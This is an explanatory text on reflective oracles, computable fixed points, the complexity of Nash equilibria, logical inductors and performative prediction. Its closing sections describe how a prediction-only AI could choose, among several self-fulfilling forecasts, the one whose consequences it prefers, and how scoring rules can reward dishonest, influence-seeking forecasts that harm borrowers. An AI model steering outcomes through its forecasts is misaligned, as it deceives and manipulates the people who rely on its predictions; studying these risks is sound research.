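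The cap rules out perfect planning because an exact comparison of two actions may take infinitely many questions. An agent can still plan k steps ahead with an error of at most ε, and can increase k and reduce ε over time. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents remain within the class. When they interact, they converge to a state where each plays close to a best reply according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts those beliefs. This state need not be a Nash equilibrium, because an agent may believe that its choice is linked to the others' choices.

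### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

A reasoner can also assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues asked how accurate such a reasoner could be about itself. They took a language that can express arithmetic and added a symbol P for the reasoner's probabilities. They required the probabilities to be coherent, meaning they respect logic. For example, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1.

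Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth in its own language, but probabilities leave more room. The reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues requires that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

In other words, if the reasoner's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. The proof that coherent probabilities can satisfy this principle resembles the one for reflective oracles:

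1. A candidate P is an infinite list of probabilities, one for each sentence, that is coherent and gives the axioms probability 1. The set of candidates is convex and compact.
2. Let F(P) be the set of candidates P′ that give probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever a < P(φ) < b is in fact true.
3. F(P) is non-empty. One member is certain of exactly the sentences that are true when the symbol P stands for the actual candidate P.
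4. F(P) is convex, because if two candidates both give a sentence probability 1, so does any average of them.
5. F has a closed graph. Suppose that Pₙ converges to P, that P′ₙ converges to P′, and that each P′ₙ is in F(Pₙ). If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large n, so P′ₙ gives "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1, and so does P′.
6. By the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to F(P), and this P satisfies the reflection principle.

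The strict inequalities prevent a liar paradox. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictions, so P(G) = 1/2. The reasoner is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or between any closer bounds on either side of 1/2, but it is not certain of the exact value, because it gives probability 1/2 to P(G) being below 1/2.

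If the principle used ≤ instead of <, then P(G) = 1/2 would make the reasoner certain that P(G) is at least 1/2. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0. No coherent probabilities would satisfy the principle. The proof would break down at step 5, because a sequence of values below 1/2 can converge to 1/2, where a new requirement applies.

The reasoner can still be certain of something false. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P(H) < 1". If P(H) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of H, which would make P(H) equal to 1. So P(H) = 1, which means the reasoner is certain that P(H) is below 1. This belief is false, but the error is smaller than any positive rational number, because the reasoner is also certain that P(H) is above every rational number below 1.

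This example also shows that the reasoner cannot be certain of the reflection principle. Suppose it were certain that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy the principle. It is already certain that P(H) < 1. It would conclude from the principle that it gives "P(H) < 1" probability 1, and then from coherence that it gives H probability 1. It would then be certain both that P(H) < 1 and that P(H) = 1, which is incoherent.

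## From an existence proof to a computable agent

The proofs of Kleene's recursion theorem and the diagonal lemma show how to construct the program or sentence they prove exists. An agent that searches for proofs up to a fixed length can run on an ordinary computer, however slowly. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that equilibria and reflective oracles exist, but its proof doesn't show how to find them.

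The difficulty of computing a fixed point already appears in the last step of the proof of Brouwer's theorem, which picks out a sequence of fully labelled triangles that shrinks to a point. A program can find a fully labelled triangle on any grid, but the triangles found on successive grids may jump between distant parts of the space, and no finite calculation can determine which ones to keep.

### A computable map with no computable fixed point

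A real number is computable if some program, given any n, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it. A function is computable, roughly, if a program can approximate its value to any precision from good enough approximations of its input. Potgieter (2008), in *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, explains two examples of computable functions on the unit square with no computable fixed point. V. P. Orevkov published the first in 1963, but his function is defined only at computable points and cannot be extended continuously to the whole square. G. Baigger's example, from 1985, is continuous on the whole square, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, but none of its fixed points are computable.

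Baigger's example relies on a kind of tree of bit strings that Kleene discovered. With all programs numbered, the goal is to find an infinite sequence of bits in which each bit i differs from the output of program i on input i. If program i never halts on that input, or outputs something other than 0 or 1, bit i can take either value.

1. Keep a string of n bits if, for every i up to n, program i on input i does not output bit i within n steps. A program can check this. The kept strings form a tree, because every beginning of a kept string is also kept.
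2. The tree has an infinite branch, because a correct choice exists for every bit.
3. No program computes an infinite branch. If program k did, it would output bit k on input k, and the string would drop out of the tree as soon as n reached the program's running time.

Each dead end in the tree is a binary string, and it corresponds to the interval of numbers whose binary digits begin with that string. These intervals cover every computable number between 0 and 1 but miss some non-computable ones. In the square, pairs of intervals form rectangles that cover every computable point. Baigger builds his function in stages. At each stage, the function moves the points well inside the rectangles found so far towards a target on the diagonal that those rectangles do not cover. Every computable point is eventually well inside the rectangles, so the function moves it. The targets converge to a point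 with non-computable coordinates, which the function leaves fixed.

The construction needs two dimensions because the function has to turn smoothly from one target to the next. In one dimension, every computable function from the interval to itself has a computable fixed point, but no single program can find one for every function. Suppose F(x) = x + c between 1/3 and 2/3, and all fixed points lie above 2/3 if c is positive and below 1/3 if c is negative. If c is 0, every point between 1/3 and 2/3 is fixed. A program that names a fixed point to within 0.1 must answer after reading c to some finite precision. If c is indistinguishable from 0 at that precision, it could still be slightly positive or negative. Any answer is more than 0.1 away from at least one of the outer regions, so it will be wrong if all the fixed points are in that region.

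Weak König's lemma states that every infinite tree of bit strings has an infinite branch. Logicians have proved that the lemma and Brouwer's theorem each follow from the other in a weak system that assumes little more than the existence of computable objects. In Potgieter's sketch of how a tree can lead to a fixed point, we divide the square into four smaller squares, divide each of those into four, and so on, and drop a square once a calculation shows that the function moves every point in it. The remaining squares form an infinite tree, and any infinite branch closes in on a fixed point.

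In *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (2012), Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues showed that finding a fixed point of a given function in two or more dimensions is exactly as hard as finding an infinite branch of a given tree. In one dimension it is easier. They also asked whether it helps to limit how much the function can stretch distances. If the function shrinks every distance by a fixed factor, like the pollster's r(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, applying it repeatedly converges to its only fixed point at a known rate. But if it may stretch distances even slightly, the task is as hard as for continuous functions in general.

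A finite game with rational payoffs avoids this difficulty. Its equilibrium conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients. If such a system has a solution, it has one in algebraic numbers, which a program can compute to any precision. A reflective oracle has to answer infinitely many questions, so this argument does not apply to it.

### A search that converges to a reflective oracle

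Leike and colleagues found a program whose output converges to a reflective oracle. It works with finite approximations:

1. List all the questions in order.
2. For each k, a "k-partial oracle" assigns each of the first k questions a probability of the answer 1, chosen from the multiples of 2⁻ᵏ.
3. To run a machine with a k-partial oracle, stop it after k steps. If it asks one of the first k questions, and the assigned probability is v, it gets the answer 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ and the answer 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ (or 0 where these are negative). Otherwise it stops without output. It also stops if it asks a later question.
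4. Test the partial oracle on each of the first k questions (M, p). If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the assigned value must be 1. If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the value must be 0. In all other cases any value passes. The test always finishes, because no machine runs for more than k steps.
5. From a partial oracle that passes, move to a (k + 1)-partial oracle that also passes and that changes no earlier value by more than 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If there is none, go back a level and try another.

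The small margin in step 3 allows for rounding, so a machine never outputs 0 or 1 with a higher probability than it would with the exact oracle. A reflective oracle rounded to the grid therefore passes the test at every level. By Kakutani's theorem, a reflective oracle exists, so the search never runs out of levels. Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the search returns to it only finitely often and eventually settles on one. Leike and colleagues prove that the limit of these partial oracles is reflective.

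One example is a machine M that queries (M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If M needs 20 steps and its query is first on the list, it never finishes below level 20, so any value passes and the search may start with 0 and stay there. At level 20, M finishes and almost always outputs 1, so 0 fails. The changes allowed between levels are too small to raise the value from 0 to 1/2, the only value that now passes, so the search has to return to level 1 and try a different starting value.

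At level 19 the answer 0 would have looked stable. A slower machine could cause the same reversal at level 1,000 or level 1,000,000, so in general nobody watching the search can know whether an answer is final. Leike and colleagues call this an anytime algorithm. A user can stop it at any time and read a preliminary answer, but does not know how far that answer is from the right one. The search is also very slow, since level 10 alone has 1,025¹⁰, or about 10³⁰, partial oracles.

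Wyeth and colleagues extended the construction to machines with more than two possible outputs, and to a stricter definition in which the oracle assigns a single set of output probabilities even to a machine that may never halt. The strategies they built from reflective oracles, including those that learn to play an equilibrium, are therefore limit-computable too.

### Why no program computes a reflective oracle

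Suppose that a program could compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3. Let T be a machine that obtains its own text by quining and uses this program to estimate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (T, 1/2). T outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T never consults the oracle and flips no coins, so it always gives the same output.

- If T outputs 1, reflection requires the oracle to answer 1 with certainty. The estimate is then at least 2/3, so T outputs 0.
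- If T outputs 0, the oracle must answer 0 with certainty. The estimate is then at most 1/3, so T outputs 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such program exists. The machine that consults the oracle avoids the contradiction because it gets a random answer, but T calculates the probability deterministically. A program that produced the oracle's answers by flipping coins would not help either, because one could compute its answer probabilities by going through the possible coin flips.

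Leike and colleagues prove that no single method can decide halting with every reflective oracle, even though these oracles answer questions about what machines output. Such a method would work with the limit-computable oracle. One could then estimate that oracle's probabilities by asking, at each stage of the search, whether the current estimate will ever change by more than 1/3. The method could answer this because it is a question about whether a program halts. At the first stage where the answer is no, the estimate is within 1/3 of the oracle's probability, and T leads to the same contradiction as before.

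Some reflective oracles reveal which programs halt. Let M be a machine that runs a program and outputs 1 if the program halts. If the program never halts, neither does M, and the oracle may answer 0 or 1 about M. An oracle that always answered 0 in such cases would solve the halting problem.

Other reflective oracles are "low", which means that a halting oracle is enough to decide which machines using the reflective oracle will halt. Their existence follows from the low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972. It says that an infinite tree of bit strings has a low infinite branch if a program can check which strings belong to the tree. The partial oracles of Leike and colleagues can be coded as such a tree, and each infinite branch gives a reflective oracle. A low oracle cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a halting oracle could decide which machines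 with a halting oracle halt, which is impossible.

With even a low reflective oracle, a program can compute an infinite branch of Kleene's tree, which no program can do without an oracle. For each i, it queries the oracle on whether program i outputs 1 on input i with probability above 1/2, and writes down the opposite of the answer. From that branch, a program can compute an infinite branch of any other infinite tree of bit strings whose membership a program can check, and therefore a fixed point of Baigger's function.

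In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) explains that a machine with any ordinary deterministic oracle A cannot compute the predictions of the best mixture over machines that use A. A machine with a stronger oracle can compute them, but it cannot compute those of the best mixture over machines that use the stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best mixture belongs to the class of machines it predicts.

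### Finitely many questions as a game

A designer who needs answers to only finitely many questions can do much better. Fallenstein and colleagues consider n questions about machines that consult the oracle only on questions from the same list, and at most B times each. They turn the list into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with actions 0 and 1, in which every Nash equilibrium gives reflective answers:

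- Each question has a main player. Its probability of playing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1.
- Each main player has B copy players. The oracle has to answer repeated questions independently, so each call needs its own player.
- Each copy player has an auxiliary player, whose purpose is to make the copy use the same probability as the main player.

For a question (M, p), the main player gets p from action 0. Its expected payoff from action 1 is the probability that M outputs 1 when the copy players' actions serve as the oracle's answers, so it prefers action 1 exactly when that probability is above p. A copy player gets 1 if it matches its auxiliary player and 0 otherwise. An auxiliary player gets 1 if it matches the main player while the copy player does not, and 0 otherwise.

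The machine that does the opposite makes one query, and makes it only once, so n = 1, B = 1 and the game has three players. Let x, c and h be the probabilities that the main, copy and auxiliary players play 1. The machine outputs 1 when the copy player plays 0, so action 1 gives the main player an expected payoff of 1 − c, and action 0 gives 1/2.

1. Suppose c < 1/2. The main player prefers action 1, so x = 1. The auxiliary player can then win only by playing 1, so h = 1. The copy player matches it, so c = 1, which is a contradiction.
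2. Suppose c > 1/2. The main player prefers action 0, so x = 0. The auxiliary player then plays 0, and the copy player matches it, so c = 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. So c = 1/2. The copy player randomizes only if both actions are equally good, so h = 1/2.
4. The auxiliary player randomizes too. It expects (1 − x)c from action 0 and x(1 − c) from action 1. With c = 1/2, these are equal only if x = 1/2.

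The oracle therefore answers 1 half the time. The machine that asks twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0 leads to a game with five players. The game's payoffs are simple fractions, but in equilibrium the main player plays 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. A program can print as many digits of this number as anyone wants, but it can't print all of them.

Any method for finding Nash equilibria can now find the oracle's answers. But even ten questions with up to three calls each require a game with 70 players, and a complete payoff table for that game would have 70 × 2⁷⁰ entries, or about 8 × 10²².

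### Finding an approximate fixed point by search

With one unknown, a program can repeatedly halve an interval that contains a crossing. Take the machine that asks twice, and give the oracle a tolerance of δ = 0.05, so that its probability of answering 1 rises from 0 to 1 as the machine's probability of outputting 1 goes from 0.45 to 0.55. If the oracle currently answers 1 with probability q, that probability should be

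F(q) = 10((1 − q)² − 0.45),

cut off at 0 and 1. If F(q) is above q, a fixed point lies higher, and if it is below q, a fixed point lies lower.

| q | F(q) | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0.227 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.2813 | 0.666 | 0.2813 to 0.3125 |
| 0.2969 | 0.444 | 0.2969 to 0.3125 |
| 0.3047 | 0.335 | 0.3047 to 0.3125 |

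The fixed point is about 0.307, and ten more evaluations would give about three more decimal places. The machine then outputs 1 with probability 0.481, which differs from 1/2 by no more than the tolerance.

With more unknowns, a program can follow the walk through doors in the proof of Sperner's lemma. Suppose two players play a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the loser pays the winner 2 if rock beats scissors and 1 otherwise. Both players use the same mixed strategy, so each gets 0 on average. Divide the triangle of possible strategies into 25 small triangles whose corners have probabilities in fifths. Label each corner with the action that earns least against that corner's strategy, among the actions the strategy uses.

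On the side of the big triangle where nobody plays scissors, only one small edge has both the labels "rock" and "paper", and the walk starts there. It passes through four small triangles and stops in the fifth, which has all three labels. At the centre of this triangle, the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors are 4/15, 7/15 and 4/15. At the exact equilibrium, they are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. At the centre, a player could gain at most 1/15 by switching strategy.

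The number of small triangles, or their counterparts in higher dimensions, grows very quickly. With ten actions and probabilities in hundredths, there are 100⁹, or 10¹⁸. A cleverer search cannot always avoid this growth. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) proves that an algorithm that can only evaluate F at points it chooses may need a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the dimension, even if it can make random choices.

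### The cost of finding an equilibrium

An algorithm that reads the whole payoff table might do better than one that only evaluates F. Computer scientists study this possibility with an abstract version of the walk, called the End-of-Line problem. Each place has an n-bit name, and two small circuits compute the next and previous places, if there are any. Given a place where a line starts, the task is to find another place where a line starts or ends. One must exist, but there are up to 2ⁿ places, and following the line may take exponentially long. PPAD is the class of search problems that translate efficiently into End-of-Line. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all the others.

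Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium to within an exponentially small error is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Their proof encodes a discrete version of Brouwer's fixed-point problem in a game, so finding equilibria is as hard as finding such fixed points. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), by Chen, Deng and Teng, reports that two pairs of researchers extended this result to three players, and proves it for two. The two-player result surprised many people because fast algorithms exist for two-player zero-sum games.

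*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains why finding an equilibrium is not NP-complete, the usual mark of a hard problem. NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack fast algorithms, but *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) points out that if they do, every fast algorithm fails on infinitely many two-player games, even when a small error is acceptable.

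Allowing a larger error makes the problem easier. For two-player games with payoffs from 0 to 1, researchers already had fast algorithms for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium (also called an ε-approximate equilibrium) for any ε above 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered that threshold to about 0.310, which is still a large error for an agent with payoffs in this range.

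Approximate equilibria are harder to find with more players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for every ε below 1 there is some fixed number of players for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes close to N^(log N) steps, where N is the length of the payoff table. If N is a million and the logarithm is to base 2, that is about 10¹²⁰ steps. The proof turns a game G into a larger game H in which the average payoff is always close to 0. If no short calculation can recover an approximate equilibrium of G from the players' strategies in H, every player in H could get nearly 1 by switching strategies. So a short calculation can recover an approximate equilibrium of G from any approximate equilibrium of H, even a poor one.

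The result assumes that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude reported algorithms that solve a standard problem in logic fast enough to refute a similar assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. Deng and colleagues note that these algorithms don't contradict the End-of-Line assumption, because they improve the exponent only by logarithmic factors, which the assumption allows.

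OpenAI also announced a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture in 2026. According to *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), the conjecture states that, for some fixed tolerances, it is PPAD-hard to find values that approximately satisfy even most of the gates in a network of simple arithmetic gates. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had already shown that, if the conjecture is true, it is also PPAD-hard to find strategies at which even most of the players in certain many-player games are close to a best reply. Each player in these games has two actions and interacts with at most three others.

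### Nearly fixed, or near a fixed point

*Strong Approximations and Irrationality in Financial Networks with Financial Derivatives* (2021) calls x a weak approximation of a fixed point if F(x) is within ε of x, and a strong approximation if x is within ε of an actual fixed point. For the functions that usually arise, a close enough strong approximation is also a weak one, but a weak approximation may be far from every fixed point.

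For two ε-grounded FairBots, the equations x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x have only one solution, in which both always cooperate. But if ε is 0.01 and both always defect, the left side of each equation is 0 and the right side is 0.01. Mutual defection therefore satisfies the equations to within 0.01, even though it is the opposite of the solution. A designer who stopped at the first weak approximation might predict the wrong behaviour.

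For Nash equilibria, a weak approximation is often good enough. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains that a weak approximation to a fixed point of Nash's map is essentially the same as an ε-approximate equilibrium. If no player can gain more than a thousandth of a cent by changing strategy, it may not matter that the exact equilibrium is far away.

Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP, which covers exact solutions and strong approximations. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) defines it by continuous maps from [0,1]ᵈ to itself that a circuit can compute using rational constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum. Finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) notes that PPAD corresponds to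 the piecewise-linear maps in FIXP. This fits the fact that a two-player game with rational payoffs always has a rational equilibrium, while a game with three or more players may have only irrational ones.

Etessami and Yannakakis also showed that any method for locating an exact equilibrium of a three-player game, even roughly, could be used to decide whether a sum of square roots is larger than a given whole number. This comparison can be difficult because the two numbers may agree to a great many digits. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) improved the known upper limit on this problem's difficulty, but its method still needs an oracle for counting problems, which are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

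### Reflective oracles with a time limit

A reflective oracle can be computable if it only has to answer correctly about machines that halt quickly. But the time limit must not grow from one call to the next. Suppose a machine with input n may take a number of steps polynomial in n. It can simulate a slow program for n steps and, if the program has not finished, query the oracle for the same machine's output on input 2ⁿ. Writing 2ⁿ in binary takes about n digits, so each machine stays within its own limit. After enough calls, the chain has simulated the slow program to the end, so the oracle would have to give the correct output of every program that halts, however long it takes.

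One proposal sets a single limit of C steps for the machine in question and for every machine it asks about. The oracle may answer anything about machines that exceed the limit. The proposal was posted on a research forum with only a sketch of its existence proof. A commenter objected that the proof was not rigorous, but expected it would work.

The finite game of Fallenstein and colleagues seems to fill the gap between the existence proof and a computable agent. Every machine stops after C steps and outputs 0 if it has not finished. In that time it can make at most C calls, each with a query of at most C symbols, so the machines can make only finitely many different queries. An equilibrium of the corresponding game gives reflective answers to all of them, and a program can compute these answers to any precision.

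The number of questions can be exponential in C, so computing the oracle takes an enormous amount of computation. The oracle would also be powerful, because it would let many machines share a long calculation that uses little memory. Each machine simulates one step, then queries the oracle for the output of the machine that starts from the next state. If the last machine outputs 1, the oracle returns 1 to the machine before it, which also outputs 1, and so on back to the start. A calculation with 100 bits of memory can take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, yet each machine makes only one call. The same commenter found this part of the proposal unclear, but the argument works if the calculation halts and every question fits within the limit. Whoever computes the oracle still has to do the equivalent of the whole calculation.

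### Market prices by brute-force search

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues described a computable reasoner that relies on approximate fixed points. Their "logical inductor" assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The prices are meant to prevent any efficient trading program from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

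On day n, the inductor combines many trading programs into a single trader, with limits on how much each can lose. It then sets the prices as follows:

1. For any list of prices, the trader specifies how many shares of each sentence it would buy or sell. These amounts have to vary continuously with the prices, and the trader deals in only finitely many sentences that day.
2. Let F add the number of shares the trader would buy to each price, subtract the number it would sell, and cut the results off at 0 and 1.
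3. By Brouwer's theorem, F has a fixed point. At those prices, the trader buys a sentence only if it already costs 1, and sells one only if it already costs 0, so it cannot make a profit.
4. Because the trades are continuous, some list of fractions near the fixed point limits the trader's profit to 2⁻ⁿ, whichever sentences are true. The inductor tries every list of fractions in turn and checks it against every combination of true and false sentences. One of the lists passes, so the search ends.

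The daily profits add up to at most 1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. This bound holds even though the inductor never finds the exact fixed point.

This also works for sentences about the prices themselves. Let G be the sentence "today's price of G is below 1/2". A trader that bought one share at any price below 1/2 and sold one at any other price would leave the inductor with no suitable price, as with an oracle that has to give a definite answer at the threshold. But this trader is not permitted, because its trades do not vary continuously with the price. A permitted trader might buy 100(1/2 − v) shares at a price v close to 1/2, with a negative number meaning a sale. At a price of 0.499 it buys a tenth of a share and makes about 0.05, which is too much from day 5 on, when the limit is 1/32 or less. At exactly 1/2 it does not trade, so it makes no profit.

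Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such sentences converge to 1/2 over time. Their program is too slow for practical use. Even with only ten sentences and prices in whole hundredths, there are 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, lists of prices to try.

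## When several agents satisfy the same specification

If a specification has several fixed points, it does not determine which one will describe the agents someone builds, and agents described by different fixed points may behave very differently.

### Three equilibria of a coordination game

Two players each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. If player 2 chooses A with probability x, player 1 expects 2x from A and 1 − x from B, which are equal when x = 1/3. Player 1's only best reply is A if x is above 1/3 and B if x is below 1/3, and the same is true for player 2 when player 1 chooses A with probability x. So there are three equilibria, in which both players choose A with probability 0, 1/3 or 1.

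Suppose the players are the oracle agents of Fallenstein and colleagues, and let action 1 be A. Utilities must lie between 0 and 1, so we halve the payoffs. Player 1's auxiliary program then outputs 1 with probability (x − (1 − x)/2 + 1)/2 = (1 + 3x)/4. The oracle must make player 1 choose A if this probability is above 1/2 and B if it is below.

| Both players' probability of A | Auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability | What the oracle must do | Each player's average payoff |
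|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | Answer 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | Anything | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | Answer 1 | 2 |

All three equilibria are consistent. When both players choose A with probability 1/3, the oracle faces a tie, so it may answer 1 a third of the time. For each equilibrium, Fallenstein and colleagues' theorem about Nash equilibria guarantees a reflective oracle that produces it and answers every other question correctly.

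A designer who knows only that the players share a reflective oracle therefore cannot predict what they will do, or whether each will get 2 or 2/3. The mixed equilibrium is the worst because the players' choices differ in 4/9 of games. People would probably leave it, since each would switch to A as soon as the other chose A slightly more often. But these agents would stay in it because an oracle's probabilities are fixed.

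In practice, the choice may depend on a detail that nobody thought about, such as the order in which a search tries values. Suppose the two players' questions come first in Leike and colleagues' search for a limit-computable oracle. If the search tries small values first, it settles on 0 for both questions, and the players choose B. If it tries large values first, they choose A.

### Players with different oracles

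Both players choose A, or both choose B, only because they consult the same oracle. Suppose player 1's oracle makes everyone who uses it choose A, and player 2's oracle makes everyone who uses it choose B. Each oracle's answers are correct for the machines that consult it, but each player wrongly assumes that its opponent consults the same oracle. Player 1 chooses A, player 2 chooses B, and both get nothing. Using different oracles would do no harm in Matching Pennies, because every reflective oracle leads to the game's only equilibrium.

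Meulemans and colleagues consider the shared oracle a limitation of both reflective oracles and their own reflective universal inductor. They call the agreement between the agents "precomputed consistency", because the oracle's answers come from a fixed point settled in advance. They would like agents to reach approximate agreement without one, but leave this to future work.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players learn to play an equilibrium. Their proof depends on the assumption, which they call critical and find hard to justify. They also see no convincing reason for a player whose strategy is private to play any particular Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone whose opponent has usually chosen rock in similar games might sensibly choose paper, although the equilibrium is to randomize.

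Wyeth and colleagues think the assumption of a shared oracle is more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, such as Self-AIXI. It uses one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment, so no other agent has to use the same one. The environment doesn't have to use an oracle, as long as it is in the class the agent considers. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like a reflective oracle. In the coordination game, a custom of choosing A would be enough.

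Whichever reflective oracle a machine uses, it can sample from any probability distribution over sequences that an ordinary program can compute to any desired precision. But Wyeth and colleagues point out that every distribution, however far from computable, becomes computable with some reflective oracle. They don't know whether all reflective oracles have anything in common beyond the ordinary computable distributions.

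The reflective universal inductor might reduce the need for agreement. If there were only one for each prior and encoding of questions, agents that shared both would automatically make the same predictions. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether the inductor is unique in this sense. The coordination game does not settle the question, because their oracle answers questions about an average over all machines, not about a chosen opponent.

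### Forecasts that make themselves true

The same problem affects a single forecaster whose forecasts change events. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors read the answer too, and it affects how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces p, the probability of success becomes

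g(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

Between 0 and 1, the product is zero only at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so these are the three correct forecasts. The forecast of 0.8 is unstable. If a forecaster keeps announcing the probability that the last forecast produced, the forecasts fall towards 0.1 when they start at 0.79 and rise towards 0.9 when they start at 0.81.

An honest oracle could announce any of the three. The startup will probably succeed if the oracle announces 0.9 and probably fail if it announces 0.1, so whoever picks the number greatly influences the founder's future. Checking the oracle's record would not reveal this influence, because events forecast at 0.1 would happen 10% of the time and events forecast at 0.9 would happen 90% of the time.

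Heitzig is mainly concerned about AI systems that only make predictions, which some researchers hope will be safer than systems that act. If such a system can choose among several correct forecasts, it could learn to choose the one whose consequences it prefers. Its training might encourage this. A common measure of accuracy is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a correct forecast p, this averages p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, but 0.16 at 0.8. So training on accuracy would favour the two more predictable futures over the third, but it wouldn't favour success over failure.

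### The most accurate forecast may be wrong

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced a general theory of such forecasts, called "performative prediction". They distinguished two goals. A model is performatively stable if, on the data that its own predictions produce, no other model has a lower error. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own predictions would produce. The optimal model's error is never higher than a stable model's, but the optimal model may not be stable.

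The startup shows the difference. With squared error, the stable forecasts are the three correct ones.

| Forecast | Resulting probability of success | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The optimal forecasts are 0 and 1, and both are wrong. Announcing 0 discourages investors so much that the startup nearly always fails, which makes the outcome easier to predict. This gain in predictability outweighs the error in the forecast.

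Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who cannot influence the event gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. The forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* reports that every such rule can reward a dishonest forecast if the forecast affects the event. A co-author agrees in the comments that a single fixed point is probably safer than several. But a single fixed point does not guarantee honesty. With the pollster's response r(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the only correct forecast is 0.6, with an average squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 0.575 produces a probability of 0.6125 and a slightly lower average error of 0.23875.

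The best forecast for the forecaster can also be bad for the people it is about. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) gives an example in which a borrower repays a loan with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. X describes the borrower, μ is how strongly X predicts repayment by itself, θ is the parameter of the lender's model, and ε is how strongly the model affects repayment. Suppose X is 1 for half of the borrowers and −1 for the rest, the lender predicts 1/2 + θX, μ = 0.1, and ε = 0.3.

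The stable model has θ = 0.1 + 0.3θ, so θ is 1/7. It correctly predicts that about 64% of the first group and 36% of the second will repay. The optimal model has θ = 1/4 and predicts 75% and 25%, but the actual repayment rates become 67.5% and 32.5%. It reduces the lender's average squared error from about 0.230 to 0.225, but borrowers in the second group default more often because the lender exaggerated their risk.

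*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) compares this setting to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's reply. A lender who looks for the optimal model anticipates how borrowers will respond to it, whereas a lender who keeps retraining treats each new batch of data as given. A stable model is a fixed point of retraining. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the 2020 paper gives conditions under which retraining converges to a stable model whose error is close to the minimum.

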